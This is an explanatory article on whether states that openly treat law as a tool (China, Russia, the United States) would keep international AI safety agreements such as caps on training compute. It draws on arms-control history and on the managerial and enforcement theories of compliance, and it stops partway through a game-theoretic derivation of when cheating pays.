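# Would states that treat law instrumentally comply with international AI safety agreements?

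## What it means to treat law as a tool

An international AI safety agreement is a treaty or looser pact in which states accept limits on how they build or use artificial intelligence. No treaty in force limits *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Diplomats and researchers have proposed limits on frontier AI and on *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without further human action. Most proposals for frontier AI would cap *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

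Such a cap would mean little without the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, and limits on weapons would also need Russia. Officials of all three countries have openly described law as something that serves the state. An *instrumental state* joins, interprets, keeps or leaves legal commitments according to what it gains from them, and says so. The question is whether such a state would keep an agreement on AI, and so whether other states should sign one with it.

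The doubt matters more for AI than for areas such as fishing quotas. A government that secretly exceeded a cap on training compute might gain a lasting military or economic lead before others reacted. A government that expects its rival to try this has a reason to cheat first or to stay out of the agreement. In *China's maritime playbook for AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, Browne (2026) saw no prospect of an arms control agreement on powerful models, because Beijing would regard one as containment.

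Self-interest can also push states towards compliance. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, notes that experts whose commentary accompanied a Chinese AI safety framework expected it to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Colville sees this as a reason for suspicion, but it is also a reason to expect some good behaviour, since a government that wants foreign customers to trust its models loses out if those models turn out to be unsafe.

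### Compliance, depth and the time it takes to notice

*Compliance* is conduct that matches what a treaty requires, whether or not the treaty caused it. For example, in the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia each promised to hold no more than 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, by February 2018. When they first exchanged figures in early 2011, the United States reported 1,800 warheads on 882 missiles and bombers. Russia reported 1,537 on 521, so it was already within both limits before making any cuts.

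*Depth* is how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. New START's limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers required real cuts from the United States and, at first, none from Russia. The treaty may have become deep for Russia later, if Russia would otherwise have built past the caps, but nobody can observe whether it would have. Compliance records often have this weakness, and perfect compliance with a shallow treaty reveals very little about how a state would behave under a demanding one.

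*Verification* is how the parties check one another's compliance. Under New START, they used satellites, regular declarations of the numbers and locations of weapons, and up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. *Detection lag* is the time between the start of a breach and the other side's response, including the months or years in which analysts argue over the evidence and ministers decide what to do.

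*Breakout* is a rapid move from compliance to a militarily or strategically decisive violation. Both countries had spare warheads in storage and missiles that carried fewer warheads than they could hold, so either could have broken out by loading the spares. Satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so inspectors visited bases and counted the warheads on missiles they chose. Loading the whole force would have taken long enough for the other side to notice and load its own. An instrumental state would compare the time it needs to break out with the time others need to notice and respond, because it collects most of the gain from a breach before anyone responds.

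### What the three governments have written and said

China has the most developed vocabulary for treating law as a tool. The Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, issued new regulations on political work in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) on 5 December 2003 (date from China Daily's *Laws and Policies*, 2009). The regulations direct the PLA's political department to "organize public opinion warfare, psychological warfare, and legal warfare" (translated in Mattis, *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective*, 2018). Chinese military writers call these the "three warfares". *Legal warfare* is the use of legal rules and arguments to weaken a rival.

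More detailed guidelines followed in 2005, but the PLA has not published them, so outsiders work from its textbooks. Elsa Kania's *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* (Jamestown Foundation, 2016) reviews three of these. One, which China's National Defense University published in 2015, teaches officers to use domestic law, international law and the laws of war to win "legal principle superiority" and delegitimise an opponent. Its first principle is to "protect national interests as the highest standard". The second is to "respect the basic principles of the law", so officers are still supposed to have a legal basis for their arguments. Kania warns that such textbooks are theoretical works, not official doctrine.

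An older training text, which the PLA's press published in 2004 and a US Air Force institute has since translated, gives a better sense of the practice. According to the text, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026), legal warfare "is not simply aimed at achieving legal victory" and has to support victory in the field. One of its examples is the 1958 shelling of Kinmen, an island that Taiwan holds just off the Chinese coast. During the bombardment, Beijing declared a territorial sea of twelve nautical miles and demanded that American ships ask permission to enter it. Washington then recognised only three miles. Twelve has since become the general limit under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so a legal claim first made as a tactic of war can become accepted law.

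Mattis thinks foreign analysts focus too much on the PLA, which belongs to the Party. He thinks they can learn more from the Party's speeches, plans and statutes than from writings for officers. In a November 2020 speech, published in official English translation as *Provide Sound Legal Guarantees for Socialist Modernization* (2023), Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, described the rule of law as "an integral part of a country's core competitiveness". He wanted China to use law abroad to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests. In the same passage, he promised to safeguard the international order based on international law and to reform unjust rules.

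In November 2023 Xi returned to the theme before the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, speaking about "foreign-related rule of law". This is the Party's phrase for the statutes, courts and lawyers that China uses in its dealings with foreigners. According to a translation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, its fundamental purpose is to "better safeguard the interests of the country and the people" and to advance law between states. This is not sinister by itself, since most foreign ministries would admit to using law for the national interest.

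Under Article 30 of China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law, the state fulfils its treaty obligations in good faith, but under Article 31 the application of treaties "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests" (official text in Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). In *China's Foreign Relations Law* (2023), Moritz Rudolf, a legal scholar at Yale, judged Article 31 the statute's most concerning provision because its wording is vague and Beijing's idea of harm may change over time.

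One can read Article 31 narrowly, as an instruction to Chinese courts and ministries about carrying out treaties at home. Even then, it fits poorly with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997. Article 27 of that convention bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Any serious limit on frontier AI would touch national security, so Article 31's exception for "security" could apply to the whole of an AI treaty.

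Russia wrote its position on international law into its constitution. In January 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that treaties and the decisions of international bodies could be valid in Russia only where they "do not contradict our Constitution". An analyst at the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2020) observed that Russia had broken international law before but was now making this a matter of principle. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the amendments that followed bar the execution of interstate bodies' decisions that conflict with the constitution, have the Constitutional Court rule on such conflicts, and empower the upper house of parliament to dismiss that court's judges. *Venice Commission denounces Putin constitutional amendments which avoid execution of ECtHR rulings* (Amnesty International, 2020) sets out the tension between these amendments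 and Article 15(4), which remained in place and under which treaties override ordinary Russian statutes.

The obvious target was the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, objected that Russia had chosen to accept the court's jurisdiction and so had committed itself to carrying out the court's judgments. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the state news agency TASS that Germany, Britain and others have similar reservations.

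Lavrov was partly right. In 2004 Germany's Constitutional Court held that German authorities could, in exceptional cases, depart from a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights to protect fundamental constitutional principles, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not directly enforceable in American courts. Russia differs in that its president can now start proceedings to dismiss the judges who would decide such cases.

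American leaders have spoken more bluntly and put less in writing. At his confirmation hearing for secretary of state in January 2025, Marco Rubio told senators that the postwar global order was "not just obsolete; it is now a weapon being used against us". That September, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". In January 2026, days after US forces seized Venezuela's president, Donald Trump told the New York Times that only his own morality could stop him, in an interview that The Irish Times reprinted as *‘I don’t need international law’* (2026). When pressed on whether his administration had to abide by international law, he said "I do", but added that it depended on the definition.

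Trump was just as relaxed about particular treaties. Four weeks before New START was due to expire, he said "If it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement. A 1951 treaty already lets American forces reopen bases in Greenland, but Trump still wanted to own the island because, he said, ownership brings things "you can't get from just signing a document".

An interview is weaker evidence of state policy than a statute. But American courts have long let a later act of Congress override an earlier treaty in domestic law, so the United States can reach roughly the same result as Article 31. American officers are also interested in using law as a weapon. *Legitimizing and Operationalizing US Lawfare*, an article in a US Air Force journal, urges the United States to define and legitimise its own lawfare in the South China Sea, where many scholars think China has been more effective.

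### Arguing, picking and deceiving

Commentators on these texts often conflate habits that have very different consequences for a treaty partner. The mildest is using law as an argument, where a state acts and its lawyers then find a rule that covers the act, or stretch one to fit. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague rejected China's expansive claims in the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines. China's foreign ministry called the ruling a scrap of paper, but its ambassador in Washington complained that the case would "undermine the authority and effectiveness of international law", a remark Kania quotes in her article for the Jamestown Foundation.

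Paul Reichler, the American lawyer who argued the Philippine case, told Browne that Beijing violates international law but still generally uses that law to justify itself, often "twisting themselves into knots", because its soft power depends on it. *Reshaping the international legal order* (2026), from the Dutch think tank The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, gives a similar picture of how China uses legal norms and institutions to advance its interests. Its lead author, Benedetta Girardi, says that "China is not rejecting the rules-based order outright". This habit may exasperate a treaty partner, but it also gives the partner some leverage, because a government that argues from a text has conceded that the text matters, and careful drafting leaves it less room to argue.

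Selective compliance is more serious. A state keeps the rules that benefit it and breaks, suspends or withdraws from the others. It may do so openly, and it doesn't break a treaty by using the treaty's own withdrawal clause. An agreement with such a state can work well for years, as long as the state gains more from keeping it than from breaking it, and the partner has to notice when that changes. On a pessimistic reading, Chinese legislators wrote selective compliance into Article 31. Trump's answer about definitions implies much the same approach.

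A state can also sign a treaty deceitfully, never meaning to keep it, because the others will disarm or relax in the meantime. The Soviet Union came close to this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972 and then violated on a vast scale for two decades. If a government approached every treaty this way, other states could learn nothing from its signature, and no treaty with it would be worth having, except perhaps one whose inspectors could expose the plan early. Arguing from law and picking among laws do not have that effect.

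None of the texts above declares an intent to deceive, though a government with that intent would be unlikely to publish it. PLA writers do recommend propaganda that hides the real aim of a military operation, but that is very different from signing an arms treaty in bad faith, and the same evidence could be used to accuse any army of that. The official statements support an expectation of selective compliance. Whether any of the three governments has gone further has to be judged from its conduct.

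### Whether every state does the same

Some scholars would say that treating law as a tool is normal for states. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner assume that states have no preference for obeying law for its own sake, and conclude that they can explain nearly all of the historical record without such a preference.

Often there is a coincidence of interest, where each state does what it would have done anyway. Sometimes there is coercion, where a strong state makes a weak one behave. Sometimes there is reciprocity, where each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Their account also includes pure coordination, such as agreeing on a signal, where nobody gains by deviating. One of their examples is the old rule that navies should spare coastal fishing boats in wartime. Navies mostly did spare them, because the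 boats were worth little, but seized them when there was a military reason to.

On this account, even states that treat law instrumentally would comply with an AI treaty if each preferred keeping its terms to breaking them. Reciprocity works only if each side cares enough about the future to forgo a quick gain and can see what the other is doing. Goldsmith and Posner also doubt that it can hold among many states at once, since each can leave it to others to punish violations. Their argument suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would be easier to sustain than a global convention.

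The theory's main weakness is that "interest" can be defined very broadly. If a wish to look law-abiding counts as an interest, almost any compliance fits the theory. The theory also largely overlooks how a treaty can change what a government wants, once ministries and companies have arranged their work around it.

In *How to Do Things with International Law* (2017), the political scientist Ian Hurd argues that asking whether states obey international law is less useful than it looks, because governments use law to justify what they do, and in doing so change what people accept as lawful. His main example is the UN Charter's ban on force. Article 51 exempts self-defence, so governments that go to war describe their wars as self-defence, and the accepted meaning of the term widens. Putin cited Article 51 on the morning he invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States invoked collective self-defence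 at the Security Council after it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If Hurd is right, governments will keep pushing to widen any exception in an AI treaty.

Small states also treat law as a tool. Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026), a reply to the New York Times interview, defends weaker countries' view that adherence to law is "the foundation of stable relations", not mere idealism. That view reflects self-interest, because countries that cannot win by force gain more from rules.

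Even if all states treat law instrumentally, it matters that some say so openly. Many governments that act from interest also have people, such as judges, legislators and military lawyers, who can hold them to agreements they have signed. HCSS puts Europe in this group, describing law as a constraint there and increasingly as an instrument of competition in Beijing. When a government writes an exception for itself into statute, or claims the right to decide when law applies, these people have fewer arguments to use against it. A Chinese official who believed that a treaty on training compute required China to disclose a military data centre would have to contend with Article 31 before any foreign government became involved.

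Announcing that one treats law as a tool also makes it easier to break an agreement. Breaking one's word is embarrassing, but less so for a president who has said that he does not need international law. China's leaders would be more embarrassed by a breach, because they still promise good faith in Article 30 and want credit for it abroad.

The announcements will also differ in how long they last. Trump's successor could quickly disown his remarks, while Russia's constitution and China's statute may well outlast the men who approved them. A government negotiating a ten-year limit on AI would therefore worry about how Beijing will interpret the treaty and who will win the next U.S. election.

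The candour still has some value. Negotiators who believe that the other side respects law for its own sake may settle for vague terms and thin inspection, but they have no such excuse with a government that has published its exception. They can assume that it will comply as long as compliance serves its interests, and focus on keeping it that way and on detecting quickly when that changes.

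## The managerial view: most breaches are not deliberate

According to the *managerial school*, most treaty breaches come from ambiguity or incapacity, and the best response is dialogue and help. If so, deliberate cheating is rare, and a government that talks about law as a tool may be less of a problem than it sounds.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes developed the view most fully, in the article *On Compliance* (1993) and the book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, had been legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Chayes had been undersecretary of the US Air Force.

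### Why states keep treaties, and how they come to break them

The Chayeses start from the fact that governments choose their treaties. A government negotiates the text, often for years, and can still refuse it at the end, so a treaty it signs should suit it fairly well. This premise easily fits a state that treats law instrumentally, at least when it signs.

Much of the compliance that follows is routine. Officials have no time to reweigh the pros and cons of every rule, and once a ministry has issued its regulations, following them takes the least effort. Governments also accept the norm that treaties are binding, so a government that departs from one has to give reasons that others will take seriously.

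Researchers cannot test this presumption by counting. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, points out that they cannot calculate an overall compliance rate because it is unclear what the total should include. A high rate could also come from treaties that require little change in behavior. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect on paper (Raustiala 2000, *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*). The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom based their main criticism of the Chayeses on states' tendency to choose such treaties.

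The Chayeses attribute treaty breaches mostly to causes other than bad faith. One is unclear text. Negotiators leave terms vague because they cannot foresee every case or cannot agree.

A cap on training compute would leave many such gaps. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations. A company spends 8 × 10²⁵ on training a model to predict text, then another 3 × 10²⁵ on improving it by trial and error. The total exceeds the cap, but the company has complied if only the first stage counts. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count failed runs, and the computation that an older model used to produce training data for the new one. Two ministries could answer these questions differently in good faith.

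A government may also lack the means to do what it promised. Under environmental treaties this is usually a problem for poor countries with few inspectors, but under an AI treaty it could affect a rich country whose ministry cannot monitor the country's own laboratories. The company knows how much computation a training run used, and the ministry mostly has to take its word. A developer can rent chips abroad or split the work between data centres that belong to different firms. A civilian ministry in Beijing, Moscow or Washington may have no right to ask what a military laboratory is training. Officials could therefore sign a false declaration without knowing that it was false.

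Great powers can use this excuse only up to a point. China already makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, so Beijing would be less convincing than most governments if it claimed ignorance about a large developer.

The last cause is that compliance takes time. A government that signs a limit on AI has to pass laws, hire inspectors and build a register of data centres. The US government might need an act of Congress before it could order a company to open its records. These steps take years, and in that time a state can be in breach while doing roughly what it said it would.

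### Why the Chayeses distrust sanctions

Punishment does little to bring a government into compliance if it misread a clause or lacks inspectors. The Chayeses add that the authority to impose sanctions is "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted", and unlikely to work anyway. A state that cuts off trade also loses that trade, and usually only a great power can organise other states to join in. Governments therefore punish unpopular states and overlook the same conduct in their friends, which lets the target dismiss the punishment as political. In an AI treaty, the states with the power to lead sanctions would also be the ones whose breaches mattered most.

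The Chayeses look for an "acceptable" level of compliance rather than a perfect one, meaning enough to protect the treaty's purpose. They expect that level to vary between treaties and change with circumstances. Police treat speed limits in much the same way. The Chayeses accept that national security treaties need stricter compliance, but they think even these can survive some violations.

An AI agreement could tolerate late paperwork, or a training run that went slightly over the cap because engineers misjudged it. But a single secret run at a hundred times the cap could defeat the agreement even if every other laboratory complied. So even if the managerial claim is true and nineteen in twenty breaches are not deliberate, that would do little to reassure a government worried about the twentieth.

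### The tools, and what they would do for AI

Compliance management, as the Chayeses describe it, begins with states reporting on themselves. Regular reports reassure governments that would comply if others did, and a missing or odd report gives them a reason to ask questions. Under an AI treaty, each government might declare its large data centres and every training run above a certain size.

The obvious weakness is that reports can be false. Raustiala notes in a footnote that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catches and may have far exceeded its quotas, so even the recorded near-perfect compliance is unreliable. Whaling inspectors had too little data to check the figures against, and an AI treaty that relied on companies' own logs would have the same problem.

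*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's AI development, recommends requesting clarification when a report looks wrong and setting up a permanent consultative commission for ambiguous findings. If the answers do not settle the matter, inspectors could investigate the particular site, activity or employees in doubt, which would be too costly to do routinely.

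Sometimes the facts are clear but the parties disagree about what the treaty requires. In these cases the Chayeses usually prefer mediation, or interpretation by a treaty body, to going to court. This approach suits an AI agreement, since a panel of engineers could rule on whether trial-and-error training counts towards a cap. It also suits the three powers, none of which accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

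Technical assistance has helped Russia comply with a treaty. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, that it could not stop making the banned chemicals on time. They agreed to a later timetable in return for reports and limits on exports, and foreign donors paid to close the factories. Production ended in 2000. Assistance would be less useful between the United States and China, because neither lacks money or engineers and each would hesitate to share its best monitoring tools. It could help more in smaller countries that host data centres but have nobody who can inspect them.

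The last tool is changing the treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large majority of parties can tighten existing limits for everyone without another round of ratification. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed cap on computation would restrict them less each year. A state that treats law instrumentally would worry about being outvoted and ask for a veto, which would let it keep an outdated cap for as long as the cap suited it.

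### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union ran the best-documented trial of these methods. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Under the ABM Treaty, they also created a Standing Consultative Commission to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each side sent a commissioner and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year for private meetings.

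The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records a secret hearing that the committee published six weeks later. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. A State Department report printed with the testimony describes eight questions that the Americans raised and six that the Soviets raised.

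Some of these were misunderstandings. In 1973 the Americans noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. The silos would have broken the Interim Agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets replied that they were building protected control posts, and in early 1977, after gathering more intelligence, the Americans accepted this and closed the matter.

Others involved a real lapse. By early 1976 the Soviets had fallen behind in dismantling old launchers that new submarine missiles were replacing. Before the Americans could raise the subject, the Soviets admitted that 41 were unfinished. They promised to finish by 1 June and to start no more sea trials of submarines carrying the new missiles until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that they did not finish until October. Graybeal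 called the delay the only clear violation he knew of, and said the old launchers had not given the Soviets a usable surplus.

The Soviets questioned American conduct too. From 1973 the United States covered some of its silos during construction work with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, for up to four weeks at a time. The Soviets objected that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The United States answered that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

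One case is harder to interpret. In 1973 and 1974 American observers saw signs that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles in flight, which could have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. The Soviets denied it, but the activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised the issue. The Soviets may have stopped because they were challenged, or because they had finished their tests.

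The commission kept working after relations soured. In June 1985, while the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of violating arms treaties, the two sides signed two "common understandings" at the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. The commission did not resolve the dispute over the large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which was a deliberate Soviet breach.

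It was also slow. The Americans found the unfamiliar silos in 1973, first took compliance questions to the commission in early 1975, and closed the silo question two years later. Both sides could tolerate the delay because missile bases take years to build.

Researchers who write about AI assume that governments would have days to respond to a concern. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to clarify. An executive council could then reprimand it, order more monitoring, or require it to give up AI hardware. The drafters hope this is quick enough that other governments will wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

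### When ambiguity is useful

The managerial account fits poorly when a government wants the text to stay unclear. Simmons notes that states' behaviour is "often intentionally ambiguous, dilatory, or confusing", and the commission had to deal with such a case.

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. The Americans wanted to define "heavy", but the Soviets said no definition was necessary. So on the last day of the talks the Americans issued a unilateral statement, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced.

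The State Department conceded that the Soviet SS-19 missile was not a violation. In 1979 the two governments agreed in the SALT II treaty on a definition that classed it as a light missile. The managerial school can count this as a success, since consultation and a revised text settled the dispute. But the Soviets had kept the missile and made no concessions for seven years.

Graybeal saw the Soviet Union as what this reference calls an instrumental state. He told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter counted to the Soviets. He did not believe they would sign an agreement they planned to cheat on, but he expected them to press any agreement to its limits.

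He also doubted that exact wording always solved the problem. Both sides had to agree on what they were limiting, but a precise number could lead the other side to design around it, and general language sometimes made it easier to challenge the other side's conduct. A compute cap has this weakness because a developer could stop one run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a cap of 10²⁶, and then start a second "project" from the finished model.

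A government with something to hide can also use consultation to delay. It can acknowledge a concern at once, answer half of it, and ask how the other side came to suspect anything, which may reveal how that side monitors compliance. Graybeal warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to learn what American intelligence could see, because he thought their uncertainty about it was among the best deterrents to cheating. The managerial school relies on openness, but here the people doing the monitoring had good reason to keep some of what they knew secret.

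Recent work on AI verification mostly plans for states that cheat deliberately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a well-resourced state that cheats in secret as the main threat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* keeps the consultative commission but adds partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

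Defenders of the managerial view can reasonably reply that even an instrumental state needs predictable rules, because it plans its own forces and industries around what other states may do. The Soviets used the commission to press their own complaints and got the shelters removed. A government that lies to such a commission risks losing a way to get its own complaints resolved.

Talk can also expose bad faith. If a government says a building is a control post, other states can check that claim for years, whereas ignoring their question would leave them guessing. In 1992 North Korea declared its plutonium to international inspectors, and their samples did not match the declaration.

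*Who Killed Sovereignty* (Perez, 1996) notes that the Chayeses stressed the progress other states were making in drawing North Korea into the system. Perez, a former State Department lawyer, thought the case also needed the older language of performance and breach. Later events fit Perez's view better. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Reporting and inspections had exposed its deception, but more than a decade of talks and pressure failed to end it.

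The Chayeses argued that a persistent offender risks isolation, a stronger threat than embarrassment, because sovereignty now largely means being a member in good standing of the organisations through which states run their common affairs. The threat is weaker for a country large enough to build rival organisations or willing to leave the existing ones.

### Whether the rules would become habits

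Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser, thought that the Chayeses had not fully explained how persuasion has a lasting effect. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), he described a process in which one party provokes a dispute that forces a government to interpret the rule, and officials, courts and legislators then absorb that interpretation into domestic law and practice. After enough repetitions, the government obeys largely because its own institutions expect it to.

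Koh uses the ABM Treaty as an example. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based missile defences. Senators, former negotiators and outside lawyers fought it for years, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the original reading. That reading applied until George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002.

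Koh's process depends on people outside the executive who can accuse their government of breaking the law and keep their jobs. The United States has many such people, and Russia and China have far fewer. The process also takes years of open argument, but an AI agreement would be new and would concern work that governments keep secret, so its hardest test might come before any court or parliament had formed a view of it.

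The companies may be a partial exception. People hired to log a laboratory's computation for a treaty would know the rule and notice an order to ignore it. In California they could report the order to a journalist or a member of Congress, but in Beijing or Moscow they would risk prison for doing so.

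## The enforcement view: deep limits need punishment

Governments mostly keep their treaties and seldom punish one another for lapses. The managerial school takes this as a sign that punishment matters little. The *enforcement school* accepts the record but argues that most treaties have worked without punishment because they require so little. In its view, deep treaties, which require more, hold only if other parties punish breaches enough to remove the gain from cheating.

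Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. Both districts' orchestras make very few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid embarrassment by playing easier pieces. She can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also accounts for the difficulty of the music.

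Governments choose which treaties to join, so a high rate of compliance could mean that states would honour any agreement they made, or only that they avoid agreements that would need enforcing.

### How much arms treaties asked

Downs and colleagues examined the depth of US arms agreements made since 1945. Several of the best-kept ones, including the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, banned weapons that neither superpower had cost-effective plans to deploy. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building, and it let both sides add missiles on submarines. In 1979, SALT II reduced launchers but allowed land-based missiles with several warheads to increase by 40 percent by 1985. Counting the cruise missiles that bombers could carry, total nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 percent.

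This weakens the best evidence for the managerial view, the record of the Standing Consultative Commission. The Commission settled most of its disputes under agreements that required both sides to give up fairly little, so its record is a poor guide to how consultation would work under a treaty that stopped a state from doing something it badly wanted to do.

The ABM Treaty became such a treaty. In 1972 neither side had the technology or the budget for a large missile defence. As the technology improved, the treaty ruled out more of what the United States might otherwise have built, while the Soviet Union grew weaker and less able to punish a breach. Downs and colleagues expected the stronger party to push against the treaty in these conditions, and thought it had already begun to. The Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret the treaty fits that expectation, as does the American withdrawal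 in 2002, six years after their article appeared.

Later agreements fit the enforcement view less well. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated the two sides' intermediate-range missiles, and the 1991 START treaty cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. Neither treaty prescribed penalties, though the cuts were deep. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system that had built those arsenals then disappeared, so nobody can estimate what it would have done without the treaties. They liken this to measuring NATO's effect by comparing Germany's conduct during and after the war. This argument is reasonably convincing for START, which was signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty, signed four years before the end, although Gorbachev's Soviet Union was already changing quickly.

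A treaty without a penalty clause can still be backed by a threat. Downs and colleagues suspect that each superpower expected the other to respond in kind to a dramatic breach, and such an expectation can deter as effectively as a written penalty.

Their example of a deep treaty with weak enforcement is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by about 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew of or suspected. Technical help and better dispute settlement would probably not have stopped a navy that was building oversized ships on purpose.

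Two of the article's other examples are weaker. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. That looks more like the arguments over ambiguous text that the Chayeses had in mind. Japan built the battleship *Yamato* 95 percent heavier than announced, but began work in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

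### Trade rules and oil tankers

Trade provides a longer record, because governments deepened one set of commitments over several decades. If the enforcement school is right, penalties should have grown as those commitments deepened.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1948, either party to a dispute could block the panel's report, and members used authorised sanctions only once. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, governments agreed to much larger reductions in trade barriers. They also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling and the right to retaliate take effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects them. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement.

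The GATT record also counts against the idea that most breaches are accidents. European subsidies to oilseed producers, American limits on sugar imports and Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus all broke GATT rules or norms. Farmers and manufacturers had lobbied for protection, and governments judged it worth granting.

The WTO's later history shows how much enforcement depends on the strongest members. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear a case. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing. The United States had pressed for binding dispute settlement in the 1990s, but it disabled the system after losing cases it thought the judges had decided wrongly.

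Both schools cite oil tankers, a more encouraging case. A 1954 international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years ships discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector in port could see. The tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry, yet compliance became almost perfect.

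Managerial scholars credit the ease of checking compliance. Downs and colleagues add that a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. Probably neither would have worked alone. An AI agreement might also be easier to check if it limited chips or data centres, which inspectors can count, instead of training runs. It would still need a penalty comparable to detaining a ship.

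### When cheating pays

Downs and colleagues also modeled two countries that set tariffs on each other's goods. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more, for a while, if it raises its own tariff while the other keeps to the deal. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

In their worked example, tariffs start at 100 percent and the interest rate is 5 percent per period. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if any breach brings back high tariffs for two periods. No punishment, not even a permanent return to high tariffs, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment does not have to be fair or resemble the offence.

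In that model the victim can respond in the period after the breach. Governments might take much longer to respond to a secret AI programme, and a simpler calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose two governments agree to limit AI, and each earns *c* per period while both comply. A government that cheats undetected earns *t*, which is more than *c*. Once the other side detects the breach and retaliates, the cheater earns *p* in every later period. The detection lag is *k* periods. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values a gain next period compared with the same gain now.

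A government that always complies collects *c* + *cd* + *cd*² and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *d*). A government that cheats collects *t* for *k* periods, worth *t*(1 − *dᵏ*)/(1 − *d*) in total, and then *p* for ever, worth *pdᵏ*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying everything by (1 − *d*), compliance is at least as good as cheating when

*c* ≥ *t*(1 − *dᵏ*) + *pdᵏ*

which rearranges to

(*t* − *c*)(1 − *dᵏ*) ≤ *dᵏ*(*c* − *p*).

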